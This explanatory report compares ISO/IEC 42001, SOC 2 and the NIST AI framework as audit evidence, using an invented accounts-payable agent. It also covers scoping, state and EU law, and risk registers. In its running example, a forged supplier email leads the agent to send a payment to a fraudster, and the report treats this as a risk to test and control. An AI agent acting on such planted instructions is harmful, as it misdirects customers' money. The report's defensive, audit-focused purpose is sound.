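# ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as audit evidence for AI systems and agents

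## Three documents and three kinds of assurance

ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are mentioned most often when an organisation has to show outsiders that it manages its AI systems responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets it. A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's safeguards. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from a US government agency and has no official certification scheme.

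A vendor may list all three together on its website, but they differ greatly in what an outsider has checked. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outsider examined how the company runs its AI work. A SOC 2 report means that an accountant examined particular safeguards and, in the fuller version, tested them over several months. A claim to follow the NIST framework may rest only on the vendor's word.

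### An invented company

From here on, this report uses one invented company as its example. The company has 120 staff and 40 customers, and it sells an accounts-payable agent, which handles the bills those customers owe their suppliers. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, in this case email and a payment system. The company builds its agent on another firm's model.

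A run is one continuous assignment, from instruction to end, and lasts up to 30 days. During a run the agent emails suppliers and may schedule payments of up to $10,000 each without approval. It logs 200,000 actions a month, or 2.4 million a year, so someone who read 1,000 of a year's entries would see one in every 2,400.

### What an auditor does

An auditor gathers evidence about a subject, compares the subject with criteria and states a conclusion. The AI standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines an audit similarly and requires the process to be systematic and independent. A longer ISO definition defines independence as auditors not being responsible for what they audit. It appears in ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways.

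Criteria are the requirements an auditor judges an organisation against. They can come from a published standard, the law or the organisation's own policies, according to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Suppose the invented company has a policy that a person must approve every payment above $10,000. An auditor can use that policy as a criterion. The software that holds these payments until somebody approves them is a control, a measure meant to reduce a risk. Evidence is anything that helps the auditor judge whether the control exists and works, such as the payment system's settings, the log of held payments, an interview with the approver or a test with an invoice for $10,001.

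A criterion is a condition that has to hold, and a control is what the company does to make it hold. Two companies can therefore meet the same criterion with different controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes the SOC 2 criteria, lists illustrative "points of focus" under them, but a company's controls need not address every point, as the accounting firm Baker Tilly explains. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

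A control may also fail to work as intended, so an auditor who has read the approval policy still wants to see the held payments. In a note to their definition, ISO/IEC caution that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

An audit follows a fairly fixed order. In ISO's sequence, the auditors review documents, plan the visit, hold an opening meeting, collect and verify information, generate findings and draw conclusions. They finish with a closing meeting and a written report. In a first-party audit, staff of the invented company, or someone acting on its behalf, audit it internally. In a second-party audit, a customer sends its own people. In a third-party audit, the work is done by a body that is neither the company nor its customer, and outsiders usually give this kind the most weight.

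Third-party work on AI management ends in either certification or attestation. Certification is a statement by a certification body that a management system meets a standard. Attestation is an accountant's opinion on a subject, which the accountant has measured against stated criteria. Accreditation is a national body's formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. A company can therefore be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and the body that certifies it can be accredited, but a company that describes itself as "accredited to ISO/IEC 42001" has confused the two terms.

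### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 through their joint committee on artificial intelligence. The 51-page standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. Standards Australia adopted the text unchanged in February 2024. A later European edition is listed in the Slovenian standards catalogue as SIST's *Information technology* (2026).

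The standard covers AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation directs its work with AI, not a piece of software. For the invented company, it would include the AI policy that top management approves, the procedure for assessing risks, the name of whoever answers for the agent, and the record of what happened after something went wrong. ISO/IEC make a modest claim about the organisation itself, that by conforming it can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability regarding its role with AI systems.

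ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify who may issue a certificate. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) explains that the standard only sets requirements and that certification arrangements are outside its scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs how certification bodies audit management systems of every kind, and national accreditation bodies decide which certification bodies to recognise. According to the certification body DQS, accreditation for AI is still being developed and the number of certified organisations is still growing. A buyer therefore has good reason to look for an accreditation mark as well as a certificate.

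The reader normally receives a short document that names the company, the standard, the scope and the validity dates. The auditors' detailed findings go to the company, which does not have to publish them.

### SOC 2 and its report

SOC 2 is the oldest of the three. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of services that certified public accountants (CPAs) offer under the AICPA's professional standards. The services are meant to help users assess the risks of outsourcing, according to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*. According to the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, a SOC 2 examination requires a licensed CPA firm. A certification body therefore cannot issue a SOC 2 report unless it is also a licensed CPA firm.

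SOC 2 examinations assess controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA revised their points of focus in 2022. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* records that this was still the text available from the AICPA on 1 November 2026. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on proposed criteria to replace them (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed changes to the rules for the system description, the part of the report in which management describes its service and controls (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

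The accountant gives an opinion on a company's description of its system and on the controls in that description, as two real reports show. The auditor of OneTrust, a software company, examined the description of its platform and the design and operating effectiveness of the controls from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. The auditor assessed whether those controls gave reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence short of certainty, that the company had kept its service commitments. A report from ContractPodAI (2025) also covers a description and its controls over twelve months, for a contract-management service with "AI Based" in its name. The opinion does not cover how often the AI misreads a contract clause.

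A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the controls at a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period and includes tests of how the controls operated. Readers of a Type 2 report get far more information than a certificate holder's customers do. They receive the auditor's opinion, management's description, and a list of controls with the tests and their results. KPMG notes that the examination also identifies deviations, which are instances where a control did not operate as designed.

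That much detail is one reason to restrict who reads a SOC 2 report. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Resources* lists restricted use among the features that distinguish the SOC reports. SOC 3 is for the general public. Deloitte's *Providing Assurance through SOC Reports* calls it a "slimmed down" report, which keeps the opinion and leaves out the detailed tests. In practice, access to SOC 2 reports is not always restricted. OneTrust posts its full report openly.

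An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a future expiry date, and the certification body returns for surveillance audits before then, while a SOC 2 report covers a period that has already ended. If the invented company's report covers the year to September and the company first allows its agent to schedule payments in October, the accountant's opinion does not cover that ability.

### The NIST framework and the absence of a formal output

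The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, after Congress had called for such a framework in a 2020 law. It sets out the qualities of a trustworthy AI system, including validity, safety, security and fairness, and groups the work of managing risk under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Use is voluntary, and NIST appoints no assessors and issues no certificates. An organisation can write its own account of how it applies the framework, or pay a consultant to write one, but the reader must then rely on that author's claims.

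NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*. One reason is a White House plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The name could change as well. Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their usage, but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The AI topic page that NIST opened in 2017 is already titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the framework under its original name. A supplier who claims to follow the framework should state which version.

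| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | ISO and IEC | AICPA | NIST |
| Subject | AI management system | System description and controls of a service | Management of AI risks |
| Assessor | Certification body, ideally accredited | Licensed CPA firm | None |
| Output | Certificate | Opinion; with test results in Type 2 | Nothing formal |
| Period covered | Usually three years' validity, with yearly surveillance audits | One date (Type 1) or a past period, often 12 months (Type 2) | None |
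| Public or restricted | Certificate usually public, audit report private | Usually restricted | Framework public, a company's own records private |

### Process, controls and behaviour

Much confusion about these documents comes from treating three questions as one: whether there is a process, whether the controls worked, and whether the AI system behaves well. The answers can differ. At the invented company, for example, a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails the agent new bank details. The agent accepts them and schedules a payment of $9,400 to the fraudster's account.

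The company had a process for payments, with a policy, a named owner and a yearly review. Its approval control also worked, because every payment above $10,000 that year waited for a person. The agent still sent a customer's money to a thief, in a payment below that limit. A sharp auditor might have asked beforehand why no control covered changes of bank details. That would have been a useful finding, but it depends on somebody thinking of the fraud in advance. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 requires the auditor to send the agent 500 forged emails and count how many it acts on.

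ISO/IEC 42001 addresses the process question most fully. It also covers controls, since the organisation must decide which ones it needs and justify leaving others out. It covers behaviour only through the organisation's own choices. The standard requires each organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it doesn't set an error rate. It uses "performance" to cover the results of AI systems as well as those of the management system. If the invented company decides that one misdirected payment in 5,000 is tolerable, the auditor can check that the company had grounds for that figure and measures against it, but a customer might not tolerate the same rate.

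A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives the strongest evidence of the three on whether controls worked, because the accountant tests them over time and reports the failures. Its processing-integrity category, which covers whether processing is complete and accurate, comes closest to addressing behaviour, but a company can leave that category out. The NIST framework covers all three questions, and its "measure" function deals with the AI system directly. But it has no assessor, so it gives advice on how to find the answers rather than an independent answer.

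Evidence about process is still of some use in judging behaviour. A behavioural test describes one version of a system under the conditions of the test, and the firm that supplies the invented company's model may replace it next month. A working procedure for retesting after each change remains useful when that happens. ISO/IEC make the related point that systems that keep learning in use change their behaviour, so using them responsibly needs continuing attention. Good process makes it more likely that somebody will notice a fault and repair it. But it is weak evidence that there is no fault, and when an agent can schedule payments while nobody is watching, somebody may notice the fault only after the money has gone.

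Some organisations have begun to examine AI systems more directly. In July 2026 NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A model's grade would only partly help the invented company's customers, because they buy a model plus instructions, tools and permission to spend. The AICPA has teamed up with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on an assurance certification that covers agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). However, a timeline that Schlenoff presented at a 2026 summit of the American National Standards Institute ends in February of that year with the entry "No consensus standards yet exist for agents". An auditor who wants to judge an agent's behaviour therefore has to choose or write the criteria first.

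## Choosing what to obtain and setting its scope

A company choosing among the three documents should first consider who will read the result. Answering the following four questions in order is usually enough to make the choice.

1. Who will rely on it? The company should name real readers, such as a customer's security team, an insurer or its own board. If 28 of the invented company's 40 customers send questionnaires asking for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, that settles most of the choice.
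2. What do those readers want to know? A SOC 2 Type 2 report suits a customer who worries about access to its payment account, and ISO/IEC 42001 suits one who asks who decided to let the agent pay bills unsupervised. A customer who asks how often the agent pays the wrong account needs test results, and good tests are scarce. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.
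3. What does a law or contract require? The exact words matter. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy a contract that calls for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, however much the underlying work overlaps.
4. What does the company already hold? A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, already has much of the machinery for ISO/IEC 42001, because the two share clause numbers, titles and core text. Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, suggests extending the existing risk register with AI threats such as bias and model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The internal audits and management reviews can serve both standards. Gierl works for Schellman, an audit firm, but the saving is plausible given how much text the standards share.

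### Which one to start with

SOC 2 makes sense as a first step when most customers are American businesses and the product handles their data or money. Its drawback is the wait, since a company that starts operating its controls in January cannot provide a twelve-month Type 2 report until the following year. It can offer a Type 1 report in the meantime.

ISO/IEC 42001 should come first when customers ask specifically about AI, when they are spread over many countries, or when the company already runs ISO/IEC 27001. It requires top management to decide on roles and acceptable risks, and a company of 120 people may never have made some of these decisions.

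The NIST framework is free, so a company can start using it immediately. It suits a company that does not yet know what its risks are, and the company can reuse the work for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. ISO/IEC refer readers to the NIST framework for a description of the roles in an AI system's life cycle.

Suppose the invented company holds no certificates and sells mostly in the United States. It could use the NIST framework now to list what the agent might do wrong, then put controls in place, start a SOC 2 period, and finally seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification. If its biggest prospect were a German manufacturer that insisted on an ISO certificate, it should seek that certification before starting the SOC 2 period. Prices and timetables depend heavily on scope, so the company should write its scope statement before asking for quotes.

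### Legal credit in the United States

Few American laws give companies a legal benefit for using these documents. The exceptions are state laws that reward companies for considering a framework, or require them to consider one, without requiring a certificate. Colorado recently withdrew the most generous of these benefits.

Texas's AI act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of uses, such as deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally encourages self-harm or crime. The attorney general enforces it, and penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds incurable. Under section 552.105(e), a defendant can avoid liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative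 AI Profile, which adapts the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems".

To get this protection, a company that complies with NIST's framework or a similar one must also discover the violation through its review. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the protection more broadly, as a defence for companies that comply with such a framework. A company that discovers the violation through red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack the system, gets the same protection without following any framework.

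ISO/IEC 42001 arguably qualifies as an "internationally recognized" framework under the Texas act, although the act does not mention it. SOC 2 is a much weaker candidate, since the AICPA did not write its criteria for AI risks. With either one, a company would have to show what it did, and a certificate would be only part of that evidence. The company should also record which version it followed, because the act refers to the most recent one and NIST is revising the parent framework. The invented company has little to gain here, since paying invoices is very different from anything Texas bans.

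Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies that use AI for important decisions about people to run a risk management programme aligned with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Fryc notes that it also made compliance an affirmative defence, which a defendant can prove to escape liability. The act never took effect, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the provisions that were removed: the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO, so a vendor's web page that still promises protection in Colorado is out of date.

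Colorado's new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The attorney general's implementing rules were an interim draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them.

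The Colorado law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. That includes a product that screens job applicants, but probably not an agent that pays companies' bills. Covered developers must tell customers about intended uses and known limitations, notify them of material updates, and keep records such as version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. A well-run AI management system may produce most of those records, which would help a developer even without a certificate.

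Montana's law does cite the ISO standard, though it misprints the number as "ISO/IEC 4200". The law, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Legislature, 2025), requires a company that deploys a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must "consider" the latest NIST framework, the ISO standard or another recognised framework, which is much less than certification requires. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they deal with recognised standards, according to Fryc. Those rules may apply to the firm that supplies the invented company's model, but not to the invented company.

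Congress could undo much of this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would override state AI laws.

The frameworks may also count in ordinary lawsuits. In cases against defendants such as a school district and a cruise line, courts have admitted industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence of reasonable care. Fryc cites these cases to argue that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to decide what reasonable care means in AI cases. The cases don't show that, though courts may well come to treat AI frameworks in the same way. Fryc also cites a case in which following industry standards did not protect a company from punitive damages, because it knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn of it or fix it. If the invented company's managers had discussed forged bank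 details in a meeting and left the gap open, a certificate might not help them much in court.

### The EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show conformity with the EU AI Act, because the certificate covers an organisation's management system, while the Act regulates particular AI systems. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, such as one that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit, a provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These requirements are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the provider cannot relax them even if its board accepts the risk. The management system that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines, by contrast, includes risk criteria that the organisation chose itself.

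Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system that includes a strategy for complying with the Act, monitoring of the product after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without having built these around the Act, even though the standard also requires a management system.

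The European standards bodies therefore drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286 ("pr" marks a draft), for the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption starts only once the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a provider should check there before relying on prEN 18286 or its final version.

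The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 did not close this gap, because the adopted text is ISO/IEC's "without any modification" and so contains no new requirements drawn from the Act. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved the standard on 13 March 2026, and its members had until September to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The 34 countries bound to adopt it include Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, where the Act is not domestic law. Adoption does give buyers across Europe a common national standard to cite in contracts and tenders, which may lead more of them to ask for the certificate.

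The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, urges insurers to use the extra 16 months to prepare. Paying suppliers' invoices is not a listed use, so the invented company probably has no high-risk duties for its agent as sold. That would change if it sold the agent to lenders to assess individuals' creditworthiness.

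### How scope goes wrong

ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to certify only part of itself. "Organization" in the standard then refers only to that part, and "top management" to the people who run it. Clause 4.3 requires the company to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties when setting the scope, and to put the scope in writing. A company can legitimately start with a narrow scope, such as one product this year, and add others later, but a narrow scope does harm when customers believe the certificate covers more than it does.

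Suppose the invented company's engineers work in a second office, and the company certifies only its headquarters, where managers write the AI policy and review risks. The auditors could find no problems without meeting anyone who changes the agent's instructions or permissions. The certificate would be valid, but a customer would learn almost nothing about the agent from it. The company would also struggle to justify that scope under clause 4.3, because its customers are interested parties and they buy the agent.

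A company can also easily leave one of its roles out of the scope. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to determine its roles with respect to the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. The invented company provides an agent, but it is also a customer of the firm that supplies the model. Suppose its support staff also use a chatbot, bought from another vendor, that reads customers' invoices. If the scope covers only "the provision of AI products", the auditors have no reason to ask who checks the chatbot's answers or where the invoices go.

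Gierl reads clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 as requiring the scope to reflect every role a company holds. The clause itself only requires the company to consider its circumstances, so an auditor may not spot a missing role. A missing role matters because different roles call for different evidence. For a provider, Gierl stresses work on bias, training data and hostile inputs. For a user, auditors look for logs showing that people review the AI's decisions, and for supplier contracts with audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and terms for ending the contract.

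A scope can also go out of date. Last year the invented company might have sold a tool that read invoices and suggested account codes for a bookkeeper to approve. This year it sells an agent that emails suppliers and schedules payments. If the scope statement names only the old tool, the certificate doesn't cover the agent. A vaguer scope such as "AI-assisted invoice software" is arguably worse, because it seems to include the agent even if nobody has assessed what it can now do. ISO/IEC allow a company to assess AI systems in groups, and grouping the agent with the old tool could hide the difference between suggesting a code and scheduling a payment.

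A company needs a rule for when to reconsider its scope. It could borrow Colorado's definition of a "material update", even where the Colorado law does not apply. The definition covers a change that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the system's relevant outputs or performance, or its stated intended use. It excludes routine maintenance and cosmetic changes. Giving the system permission to schedule payments would plainly qualify, and a new version of the underlying model might too.

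### A poor and a good scope statement

A poor statement for the invented company might read:

> The AI management system covers the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence at company headquarters.

A customer can't tell from this whether the agent is in scope, and the engineers' office is out. "Responsible" adds nothing, because the auditor is there to judge how the company manages its AI. A better statement takes more words:

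> The AI management system covers the design, testing, sale, operation and support of the accounts-payable agent, from both company offices. It includes the agent's access to email and its authority to schedule payments of up to $10,000 each without approval, in runs of up to 30 days. The company acts as provider of the agent, as customer for the outside model the agent runs on, and as user of a support chatbot that reads customers' invoices. The system covers how the company selects, tests and monitors the outside model, but not how the supplier trains it. It also excludes the company's older invoice-coding tool.

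A buyer can compare this statement with the product on the order form and see what is missing. The exclusions show the buyer what to ask about elsewhere, starting with the model supplier. Stating the payment limit and the length of a run also makes it harder for the company to expand the agent's powers quietly. If it raises the limit to $50,000, for example, it has to correct the statement. If a certificate has room for only a sentence or two, the company should include the product, the payment authority and the roles, and give customers the full statement on request.

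The company can use the same facts to set the boundaries of a SOC 2 report. It should include the processing-integrity category as well as security, because its customers care whether payments are correct. It should also start the reporting period only once the agent has authority to schedule payments, or warn customers that the report doesn't cover that authority.

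## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to write down

Once the invented company has settled its scope, it can start on its other documents. The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, which fill only about twelve pages. Most of the rest of the standard is annexes.

The standard uses the term "documented information" for whatever a company must write down and maintain. It covers plans and policies as well as evidence of what happened, such as a log of held payments. ISO/IEC accept any format, so a ticket in the engineers' tracking software can count as much as a signed PDF. A company does not have to work through the clauses in order, but doing so is sensible because the risk work in clause 6 depends on the scope and policy that come before it.

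### Scope, policy and roles

Besides the written scope, clause 4 requires a written description of the management system, including its processes and how they interact. The company must also consider whether climate change is relevant and choose which outsiders' requirements it will address. The clause does not expressly call for a record of these decisions, but brief notes will help the company explain them later, for example why it considered its customers' suppliers and not its own.

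Clause 5 requires top management to establish a written AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system. A page of generalities could meet these conditions. The invented company's policy would be more useful with a sentence such as "no agent may redirect a customer's money based on an email alone", because staff can check a design against it.

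Top management must also make somebody responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance. The clause requires management only to assign and communicate these roles. Gierl lists a roles-and-responsibilities document as mandatory, which goes slightly beyond the clause, but without one a company would struggle to prove that it had communicated the roles.

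### Assessing a risk

Clause 6 requires an organisation to keep records of its AI risk assessment process and of what it did about the risks it found. In the assessment, the organisation identifies what could help or hinder its AI objectives, estimates the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood, compares the results with its criteria for acceptable risk, and ranks the risks for treatment. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results".

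Suppose one of the invented company's objectives is to pay the right supplier. The forged email with new bank details is a risk to that objective. The company decides to accept at most one misdirected payment every five years across all its customers, or 0.2 a year. Its records show that 50 forged requests reached the agent last year. Its engineers then write 100 forged emails and send them to a test copy of the agent, which accepts three. At that rate, the company should expect 50 × 3% = 1.5 misdirected payments a year, more than seven times its limit.

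The entry in the company's risk register should give these figures, the date, the versions of the agent and the outside model, and the name of the person responsible for the risk. Without the version numbers, next year's assessment could not be compared with this one.

### Treating the risk

NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The invented company could avoid this risk by refusing all changes of bank details by email, or transfer part of it to an insurer. The company decides instead to mitigate the risk by having the payment system freeze any payment to a changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

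In drills, employees wrongly release one forged request in 20. That brings the expected number of misdirected payments down to 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 a year, or about one every 13 years, which is within the limit. Clause 6.1.3 requires the company to write this up as a risk treatment plan. A designated manager must approve both the plan and the risk that remains after treatment, called the residual risk.

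The figure of 0.075 is uncertain because three failures in 100 tests are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 8.5%. That rate would put the residual risk at about 0.21 a year, just over the limit. The calculation also assumes that emails that fool the agent are no more likely than others to fool employees. ISO/IEC 42001 does not say how many test emails are enough, so the company should probably run more tests before its manager signs.

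The company must next compare its controls with the 38 in Annex A, to check that it has not left out a necessary one, such as a log that would let it trace a bad payment back to the email that caused it. BARR Advisory's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025) describes Annex A as a set of suggested controls, to which a company may have to add its own. None of the 38 is about phoning a supplier, so a company that copied the list instead of first choosing its own controls would miss the one measure that stops this fraud.

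### What the four annexes are for

Annexes A and B are normative, meaning they form part of the standard's requirements, while Annexes C and D are informative and offer background. A company can still exclude any of the 38 controls in Annex A if it gives a reason.

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control and takes up 25 of the standard's 51 pages. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides, *Implementation of 42001*, point out that the annex is normative but consists mostly of "should" statements. Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to consider this guidance, but not to follow it.

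Annex C lists possible objectives, such as safety and robustness, and possible sources of risk. According to the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), these sources include the level of automation and the complexity of the environment. Both apply to an agent that pays bills from an open email inbox, so the annex is a decent checklist for the risk assessment. Annex D covers using the standard in different sectors and alongside other management-system standards.

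### The 38 controls

Two crosswalks, tables that match one framework's provisions to another's, give the titles of the controls. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the controls to a Singaporean testing framework. NIST's crosswalk matches them to NIST's own framework and uses Annex B numbers (B.6.2.8 is the guidance for control A.6.2.8).

| Group | Controls | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
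| A.2 Policies | 3 | AI policy, alignment with other policies, review of the policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities, reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Resource documentation, data, tooling, computing, people |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assessment process, its documentation, effects on individuals and groups, effects on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Development objectives, development processes, requirements, design documentation, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, technical documentation, event logs |
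| A.7 Data | 5 | Development data, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, external reporting, communication of incidents, other information |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Processes for responsible use, objectives for responsible use, intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocating responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

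Many secondary lists of these controls contain errors. Gierl gives the correct total of 38, but the group sizes in the same article add up to 27. The article also places human oversight at A.8.4, which is the control on communicating incidents. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* gives A.2.3 as "AI roles and responsibilities", but A.2.3 is about aligning the AI policy with other policies. The crosswalks have small flaws too. NIST worked from the final draft and mislabels a few entries, and the two tables disagree on whether A.6.1.3 concerns "responsible" or "trustworthy" development. A company should take the titles for its own documents from a purchased copy of the standard.

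No ISO/IEC 42001 control has "human oversight" in its title, but NIST matches processes for human oversight to the controls on development processes, technical documentation and user documentation. The invented company could therefore document its rule that a person approves payments above $10,000 under several controls, and it should say which.

For a company that runs an AI system every day, some of the controls matter much more than others.

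**Verification and validation (A.6.2.4).** Verification checks that the company built what it specified, and validation checks that the result suits its purpose. For the test with the 100 forged emails, the company should keep the emails, the agent's responses, the pass mark it chose beforehand and the reason for choosing it.

**Deployment (A.6.2.5).** A release record should show which version went live, which tests it passed and who approved it. NIST matches this control to an outcome that calls for the organisation to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits of that finding. If the engineers tested the agent only on emails in English, the release record should include that limit.

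**Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6).** NIST matches more of its outcomes to this control than the title suggests, including retiring old systems and monitoring pre-trained models. The example company would therefore record each change to the outside model and the tests rerun afterwards.

**Data provenance (A.7.5).** Provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it. According to Standards Australia, the guidance encourages organisations to document sources, labelling, transformations and known biases. The invented company should also record who provided each supplier's bank account number, when, and who confirmed it by phone, although people usually discuss provenance in connection with training data.

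**Communication of incidents (A.8.4).** The company needs a written plan for whom to tell when the agent pays a thief, how quickly, and what to tell them. NIST matches the neighbouring control, "external reporting" (A.8.3), to collecting feedback and problem reports from people outside the company, rather than to publishing reports. A supplier who never received a payment should therefore have a way to report it.

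**Intended use (A.9.4).** The company should state what the agent is for and check that people use it that way. If a customer starts using the agent to negotiate discounts with suppliers, the test results for paying invoices may no longer apply.

**Responsibilities, suppliers and customers (A.10.2 to A.10.4).** The model supplier, the invented company and the customer are all involved in each payment. A one-page table can show who tests new model versions, who sets payment limits, who phones suppliers and who reports a fraud. Drawing up the table tends to reveal gaps. For instance, the company and the customer may each assume that the other checks changed bank details.

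### Event logs

Control A.6.2.8 requires a company to decide at which stages of the life cycle it will keep event logs, "but at the minimum when the AI system is in use" (Aviso Consultancy's wording). The invented company can leave its early experiments unlogged, but it must log the live agent unless it excludes the control, which would be very hard to justify for a system that spends customers' money.

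The control leaves most other matters open. AgenticRail's *ISO 42001 A.6.2.8* lists four: when the system must write an entry, what the entry must contain, how to protect it from alteration, and how to link the entries from a multi-step task. AgenticRail sells a logging product meant to fill these gaps, so it has an interest in finding them. But the list is consistent with the University of Edinburgh's more general remark that the life-cycle controls leave many details undefined.

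An entry that reads "payment scheduled, 14:02" is a minimal event log. To investigate the forged email, the invented company would also need the entry to identify the run, the email the agent relied on, the old and new account numbers, the model version and the employee who phoned the supplier. It would want a copy that neither the agent nor its engineers could edit. It would also have to decide how long to keep the entries, and any period shorter than a 30-day run would be too short.

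A separate standard with more detailed rules on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, has reached the final-draft stage. It sets out requirements and an information model, a common structure for the entries. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. The company can write its own logging specification in the meantime, but if an agent acts for weeks, even a complete log is of limited use unless someone has time to read it.

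### Three rows of a Statement of Applicability

The Statement of Applicability lists the controls that the company considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. In practice, it has a row for each of the 38 controls in Annex A and for each control that the company designed itself. A company can exclude a control when neither its risk assessment nor an outside requirement makes it necessary. It can also exclude a control for one AI system and keep it for another.

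The risk of forged bank details might lead to these three rows, among others:

| Control | Included? | Justification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own control: hold on changed bank details | Yes | Brings the risk of paying forged accounts within the company's limit. Annex A has no equivalent. | Payment-system settings, records of phone calls, drill results |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Yes | Lets the company trace a misdirected payment to its cause and find others from the same run. | Logging specification, log of a sample run |
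| A.7.6 Data preparation | No, for the agent | The company does not train or fine-tune the model. The risk comes from emails that arrive during runs, and no law or contract requires this control. Review if the company begins fine-tuning. | Technical description of the agent, supplier contract |

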